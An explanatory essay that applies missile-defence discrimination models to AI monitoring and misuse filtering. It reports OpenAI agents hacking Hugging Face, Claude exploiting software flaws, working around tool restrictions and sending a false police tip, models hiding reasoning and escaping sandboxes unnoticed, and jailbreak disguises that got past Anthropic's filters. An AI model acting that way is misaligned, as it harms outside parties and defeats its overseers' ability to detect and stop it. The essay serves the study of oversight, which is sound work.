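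AI reviewers make this kind of search possible, and companies also use them for routine monitoring. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's system has reviewed tens of millions of sessions in which agents wrote code inside the company, and it did better than relying on people to report problems. But AI reviewers also make errors, and people still have to handle the cases they can't resolve.

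### What false alarms do to reviewers

The example assumed that reviewers recognise every real alarm they examine. Hospitals have long experience with alarms that are mostly false. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day, about once every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8 percent were false.

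Nurses seem to respond more slowly as alarms that need no action accumulate. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. They found that 87 percent of alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Workload may explain part of the delay, since a very sick patient both sets off alarms and keeps the nurse busy. Even so, only about 0.02 percent of alarms in the first row of the table above are real, a far smaller share than on either ward.

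Because of alarm fatigue, lowering a monitor's threshold can let more bad sessions through. Suppose a sensitive monitor flags 90 percent of bad sessions, but its reviewers are so used to false alarms that they dismiss half of the real ones. Only 45 percent of bad sessions are stopped. A less sensitive monitor that flags 70 percent, and whose reviewers dismiss only a tenth of the real alarms, would stop 63 percent.

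A false alarm takes up ten minutes of a reviewer's time and may also make that reviewer worse at judging the next alarm. If so, the loss from each false alarm, c, rises with the number of false alarms. Wasting an interceptor has no similar effect, because the remaining interceptors are as accurate as before.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool finally raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents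 were responsible.

OpenAI published new monitoring rules in August, partly in response to that attack. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Such gaps matter more than any choice of threshold, because leakage is 100 percent wherever nobody is monitoring. The new rules require monitoring for all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. They also cover all other tool use by Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities.

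An alarm now has to pass through several stages before it can stop any work:

1. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that it produces at each step.
2. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. Each further investigator uses more computing power. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
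3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity.
4. The teams then have another 30 minutes. Unless they can show conclusively that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. If running the agents cost $5 million, monitoring them would cost about another $1 million. That is expensive, but it allows every session to be reviewed with little staff time.

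The default to stop in step 4 resembles an engage-all policy, but the earlier stages make it far more selective. Although OpenAI's description of the rules gives no error rates, the million-session example can show the effect. Suppose the first classifier has a k factor of 3, and two investigators then examine its alarms in turn. Suppose also that each investigator clears 99 percent of the false alarms that reach it and passes on 90 percent of the real ones.

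| After this stage | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | about 43,000 | 9.0 | 0.02% |
| First investigator | about 430 | 8.1 | 1.9% |
| Second investigator | about 4 | 7.3 | 63% |

Pausing a session on the classifier's alarm alone would be worthwhile only if a miss were almost 4,800 times as bad as a needless pause. If the second investigator also upholds the alarm, pausing is worthwhile even if a miss is somewhat less harmful than a needless pause. However, leakage rises from 10 percent to 27 percent because each investigator dismisses some of the real alarms.

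These figures are optimistic because they depend on the stages' errors being independent. If a legitimate security test looks like an attack to the classifier, it may well look like one to both investigators too. An attack that looks like routine maintenance may get past all three.

The time limit acts as a further stage of filtering. Suppose the teams receive 100 alarms, of which ten are real, and can prove within half an hour that 80 of the 90 false alarms are false. Half of the 20 remaining alarms are real. An alarm that the staff cannot clear is therefore more likely to be real, provided they had time to investigate it.

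OpenAI's default also protects the company when reviewers have no time to investigate an alarm. Suppose 60 high-priority alarms arrive and the teams can investigate only 50. If work could continue until someone proved a threat, the other ten sessions would carry on and any real attack among them would succeed. Under OpenAI's rule, those ten sessions stop until someone proves the alarms false. The strongest reason for placing the burden of proof there is that overloaded reviewers then delay work instead of letting attacks through. The rule gives less protection against tired reviewers, who may declare an alarm false too readily, although the demand for conclusive proof should help.

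A needless pause also does less permanent harm than a needless interceptor launch, because the agent can usually resume. But long pauses are expensive. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks as a precaution while it strengthened its safeguards, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the rules. It reported that the wider security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A single alarm would stop much less work, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a rule that often paused a major training run would be hard to keep.

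### Stop first or investigate first?

OpenAI's rule allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 to investigate it, so an agent could keep working for an hour after the monitoring system first detects a problem. An agent that is deleting files or copying data could finish long before then.

In some of its tests, Anthropic stops the work before anyone investigates the alarm. The classifier described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape a testing environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. When it raises an alarm, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then investigate.

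The best order depends on how quickly the harm would happen and how much a needless stop would disrupt. Ending a harmless test by mistake does little damage if the researchers can run it again, but ending a week-long project for a customer could waste days of work. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents compromises by pausing the session and letting the user decide. This spreads the reviewing among many users, each of whom probably knows what the agent was supposed to do. But some of them will learn to press "continue" without looking, for the same reason that nurses respond more slowly to alarms after many false ones.

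OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying a small set of earlier sessions in which a model had misbehaved. Such replays help estimate how much misbehaviour gets past the monitor, but a company also has to run it on ordinary sessions to find out how often it would interrupt honest work.

### When detection comes too late

An alarm can stop an agent only while the agent is still working. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported four kinds of cases, which the company had found mostly by reading old transcripts. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US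 government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Anthropic was slow to detect these cases. In July, Claude sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police objected to the two months Anthropic took to detect the tip and tell them. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic found out only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the set that contained this incident.

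Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic is treating every test as a possible threat, including those meant to show how Claude handled real tasks with internet access. Nearly all of the affected tests would presumably have been harmless.

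This is clearly an improvement for the owners of outside websites, who never agreed to take part in Anthropic's tests and gain nothing from them. If the block works, it stops this kind of leakage completely, without anyone having to tell a good session from a bad one. But in the January case and three others, a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet even though Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

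The suspension mainly harms research. Anthropic can no longer watch how a new model behaves on live websites before customers use it there, while customers' agents can still make the same mistakes. A copy of a website can replace the real one in some tests, but it won't reproduce everything, and a model that recognises the copy may behave differently. If the suspension is long, a model's first realistic test could therefore happen when the public uses it, rather than when Anthropic's own staff do.

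It is hard to say how long a suspension the incidents justified. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs affected, so outsiders can't estimate the base rate. The known cases did little harm, which argues against a long stop. Yet a company that takes two months to notice an action can't rely on alarms to limit the damage from a worse one, and most tests can wait a few weeks. A short suspension therefore seems reasonable. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the report, which is encouraging, though the company already knew what those cases looked like.

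The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a similar decision after a more serious incident and chose a narrower pause. Agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused only its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. The incident became public in August, and by 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing. Even with this narrower pause, the work occupied several teams.

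### Why better models can be harder to monitor

Engineers can improve a monitor, but the agents it watches are changing too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, from AISI's tests of new models before their release, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that models have usually needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor can read what they write. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. As models solve harder problems this way, their written reasoning gives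 a monitor less evidence.

Recent models are also better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often they would do this without an instruction. OpenAI's investigators rely partly on written reasoning, so either change could make them less accurate. Its first-stage classifiers read internal activity instead and may be less affected. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI says it does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

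In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. An unnamed developer's model, the newest that AISI tested, did so in 32 percent.

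These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused 64 percent of the time, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The results are better evidence of what the model can do when instructed than of what it would choose to do in ordinary use.

Part of the increase may come from greater skill at breaking out rather than at avoiding the monitor. If it all came from avoiding the monitor, the bell-curve model would give a rough idea of the consequences. A rise in leakage from 15 to 45 percent at the same threshold would mean that the k factor had fallen by about 0.9. In the example with a million sessions a day, a fall from 5 to 4.1 would raise false alarms from about 100 to about 2,400 if the company still wanted to miss only one bad session in ten. It would then need about 50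 reviewers instead of three.

The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. One likely reason is that a longer escape gives the monitor more evidence. If so, a stronger sandbox makes escape harder and also makes attempts easier to recognise, because the agent has to take more steps. Fewer harmless sessions then have to stop.

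## What can a defender do besides blocking everything or letting it through?

In the simplest model of missile defence, the defender sorts objects into two groups, warheads and decoys. Weiner and Rocklin also worked out the best policy when the defender can put an object in a third group, "uncertain", and look at it again with a better sensor before deciding.

### A second look at the doubtful objects

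A precise sensor often can't measure every object in a large attack, so the defender can first measure everything with a crude sensor and set two thresholds on its score. The defender fires at objects above the upper threshold, ignores those below the lower one, and sends only those in between to the precise sensor. The thresholds are set so that the average number of objects in between is no more than the precise sensor can handle.

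Weiner and Rocklin's example has one warhead and ten decoys. The crude sensor has a k factor of 1 and measures all eleven objects. The precise sensor has a k factor of 3 but can measure only three objects. Used alone, it has to pick those three at random. The table shows the average leakage with perfect interceptors, calculated from Weiner and Rocklin's bell-curve model.

| Average number of shots | Crude sensor alone | Precise sensor alone | Crude, then precise |
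|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 29% | 42% | 13% |
| 8 | 6% | 6% | less than 1% |

Using both sensors lowers leakage by 31 percentage points when the defender has one shot, but by only about five when the defender has eight, because a defender who can fire at eight of the eleven objects will probably hit the warhead anyway. The proportional reduction is larger with eight shots, though, so a defender who can tolerate almost no leakage would still want both sensors.

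The crude sensor helps mainly by choosing what the precise one looks at. If both sensors could measure everything, the defender would multiply each measurement by its sensor's k factor and add the results:

s = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two measurements, in standard deviations. The average warhead then scores k₁² + k₂² more than the average decoy. If the sensors' errors are independent, the standard deviation of s is √(k₁² + k₂²), so the combined k factor is

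k = (k₁² + k₂²) / √(k₁² + k₂²) = √(k₁² + k₂²)

For k factors of 1 and 3, this is 3.16, hardly better than the precise sensor alone. Two sensors with k factors of 2 would give 2.83.

A defender with poor discrimination may not have a precise sensor. The crude sensor must also discriminate to some degree, because at k = 0 the objects sent for a second look would be selected at random. Weiner and Rocklin found that when the precise sensor's capacity is limited, the crude one must reach a minimum quality to meet a given leakage target. If the crude sensor classifies a disguised warhead as harmless with high confidence, the precise sensor never examines it.

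### Two-stage filters for AI

The filter that Cunningham and colleagues built to succeed Constitutional Classifiers also works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity the model already produces as it writes. For one medium-sized model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic can therefore run the probe on everything.

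If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the request and the answer together. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, much like s above.

In Anthropic's month-long test on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage. That is 55,000 out of every million requests, while the system refused only 500. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have produced 110 times as many refusals. Because a false alarm from the probe uses only a little computing, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low.

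| Filter design | Computing cost, compared with the old filter | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter: separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a technique that produced detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The version of the filter published in 2025 added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model. If the old filter added the same amount, the new one adds less than 1 percent. Some of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, not from the two-stage design. The final version refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs,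 so its clearest advantage over them is its low cost.

A second check helps only if it is good enough to correct the first. In the tiered filter that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested, the same model, Jev, did both checks, and the second used only the answer, not the question. Adding the second check reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5 to 5.6 percent but raised wrongful refusals from 1.6 to 4.0 percent. One of the researchers read the 13 answers that the second check had blocked and found that six were harmless.

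Spending more computing on the same text will not help when a harmless request and a dangerous one have identical wording.

### When two layers fail together

If two layers each let through 10 percent of threats and their errors are independent, only 1 percent of threats get through both. Independence is a strong assumption. If the layers' scores for threats have a correlation of 0.5, about 3 percent get through both, and at a correlation of 0.9, about 7 percent do. If the layers always make the same mistakes, the second adds no protection.

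Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of combining sensors. If two sensors each have a k factor of k, and their errors have correlation r among both warheads and decoys, their combined k factor is k√(2/(1 + r)). With k = 2, the combined k factor is 2.83 if the errors are independent, 2.31 if r = 0.5, and 2.05 if r = 0.9.

Attackers have reason to look for disguises that get past every layer. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways around Anthropic's old filter, which checked requests and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, so the request looked harmless. The attacker could also ask the model to answer in riddles or code words, which were hard for a classifier to detect as harmful without seeing the question.

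Replacing the two classifiers with one that read the whole exchange roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses. Sharing information between layers can therefore matter more than adding another layer. Weiner and Rocklin found something similar for a defence with one layer in midcourse and another near the target. A good first sensor could largely make up for a poor second one if the first layer passed on its measurements. Otherwise, both sensors had to be fairly good.

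The disguises can also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. When Anthropic's researchers applied two such techniques to a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and to 49 percent with the other. The researchers still worry that attackers will find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

A defender needs layers that measure different things if their errors are to be more independent. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal activity while its classifier reads text, and their scores on attempted jailbreaks were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Adding more sensors helps a defender little if they all measure the same poor signal.

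### Giving a partial answer

Unlike an interceptor, which can't partly destroy an object, an AI model can answer part of a question. For example, the system can pass the request to a fallback model, or the original model can give general information and leave out the dangerous details.

OpenAI calls the second approach "safe completions" and used it to train GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why the company wanted to move beyond a choice between full answers and refusals. They gave an older model, o3, two differently worded requests for the same information on how to design a circuit to ignite firework material from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when it sounded more suspicious. When given the first version, GPT-5 declined to provide the figures but pointed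 to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

During training, each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A clearly dangerous answer earns no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it is unhelpful. The model can earn a high reward by answering fully when that is safe, or by explaining what it can't provide and suggesting a safer alternative.

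To isolate the effect of this method, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe completions and one with refusals. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

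The remaining failures also seem milder. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7 percent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The grader was also an AI model, though the human reviewers found a similar pattern on other prompts.

Under the cost rule, a partial answer is best when the chance that a request is malicious falls between two thresholds. Suppose a partial answer harms an honest user 30 percent as much as a refusal would and gives an attacker 10 percent of the help in a full answer, and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the company can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse when the chance of malice exceeds 1 in 1,001. If it can also answer partially, it should answer fully below about 1 in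 3,000, refuse above about 1 in 144, and give a partial answer in between. The requests in between form an "uncertain" group like Weiner and Rocklin's, except that the company can act on them immediately.

Partial answers can work even if the company knows nothing about who is asking, because everyone gets the same safe version. The model has to identify which details are dangerous, which may be easier than judging intent. But partial answers don't help when honest and malicious users need the same detail. A biologist designing a protein, for example, needs the actual sequence, so general advice isn't enough. An attacker may also be able to assemble a dangerous answer from several harmless-looking ones.

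For requests that a model should still refuse, *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to have the model explain its refusal and suggest constructive alternatives. This reduces the harm of a wrongful refusal without giving an attacker more help.

### Shooting, looking and shooting again

Missile defenders can save interceptors by firing some, checking whether they destroyed the target, and firing again only if they missed. Weiner and Rocklin recommend this tactic, known as shoot-look-shoot, when interceptors are limited and there is enough time. They prefer firing several at once when time is short and interceptors are plentiful.

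Suppose each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success, as in the American tests, and misses are independent. Firing four at each of eleven objects uses all 44 interceptors. If the defender fires two at each object, checks the results and fires two more only at the objects that were missed, it uses about 26 on average. Either way, each object has a 4 percent chance of being missed.

The saving depends on the check. If it wrongly reports one surviving object in ten as destroyed, the chance of missing an object rises from 4 to about 6 percent. If the defender doesn't trust the check and fires the second pair anyway, nothing is saved. Poor discrimination can also make the check harder, because a defender who can't tell a warhead from a balloon before a collision may not know afterwards which one it hit. The second pair also has to be launched in time to reach the target.

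An AI company can do something similar by answering a doubtful request and investigating later. Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days and can search it. SecurityBrief Asia reports that one purpose of this is to detect attacks spread over many requests. If Anthropic finds such an attack, it can close the account or warn somebody.

Reviewing answers later works better against long projects than against single questions. Suppose each answer gives reviewers an independent 5 percent chance of recognising an attacker. If the attacker needs 50 answers and the reviews keep pace, the company has a 92 percent chance of noticing before the attacker has them all. If the attacker needs only one answer, the chance is 5 percent, and by then the company can't take the answer back.

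Acting later therefore works only if the harm develops slowly and the company has a record it can search. Some customers don't want to provide that record. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems.

The company can also delay the answer while a person reviews the request. This is safer than investigating afterwards, because the attacker gets nothing in the meantime. But it makes honest users wait and takes up reviewers' time. A reviewer who sees only the same ambiguous text may do no better than the classifier. Reviewers are more useful if they can ask the user for evidence, and the company can collect much of that evidence before the user sends any requests.

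### Checking who is asking

Military aircraft carry transponders that identify them to their own side, so a radar crew doesn't have to rely on an aircraft's shape or course. Vetted access identifies AI users in a similar way. A company checks who they are and what work they do, then gives those it approves a model with fewer restrictions.

Under the cost rule, approval is another measurement with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and half of honest users but only 1 percent of malicious users obtain approval. An approved user then has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being malicious. The company can therefore relax its filter for approved users even if it gets no better at judging requests.

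By the same calculation, the share of malicious users among those without approval rises to about 1 in 5,000. The half of honest users who couldn't or didn't get approval look twice as suspicious as before, although they have done nothing differently.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026:

| Level | Work it is meant for | Who may apply | Approved users per organisation | Target time for review |
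|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps with reviews |

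The programme excludes free accounts. Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work. A newly founded firm may therefore have to wait a year, and a talented independent tester can get Defense access but not Red Team access. Approved users still run into some wrongful blocks.

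OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, gained a second, higher level of access in August (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but at first only to a few approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

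Both companies are trying to reach defenders with less money by offering credits, though credits don't help people who fail the vetting. OpenAI offers $1 billion in credits on its *Daybreak* page and, in *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, announces a pilot with training and hands-on help for local governments and water systems. Anthropic promises $35 million in credits, mainly for securing open-source software, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

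Biologists who work alone have fewer options. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove that they belong to an organisation and have authority to apply on its behalf. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a related scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with looser biology filters.

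These programmes also give the companies influence over who succeeds in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that a security firm's ability to compete now depends partly on its access to the best models. Rejecting a firm, even for good safety reasons, may therefore help its rivals.

Vetting requires evidence that is harder to fake than an innocent-sounding request. But a government weapons programme could probably set up a convincing laboratory, and a real laboratory may employ someone dangerous. Criminals can also steal an approved user's account. To make account theft harder, Anthropic requires organisations in the cyber programme to use multi-factor authentication and short-lived access keys.

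Anthropic also takes precautions in case someone it has approved intends harm. It keeps some activities off limits at every level, generally requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, and can withdraw access. These precautions partly compensate for vetting mistakes, provided that Anthropic can recognise misuse.
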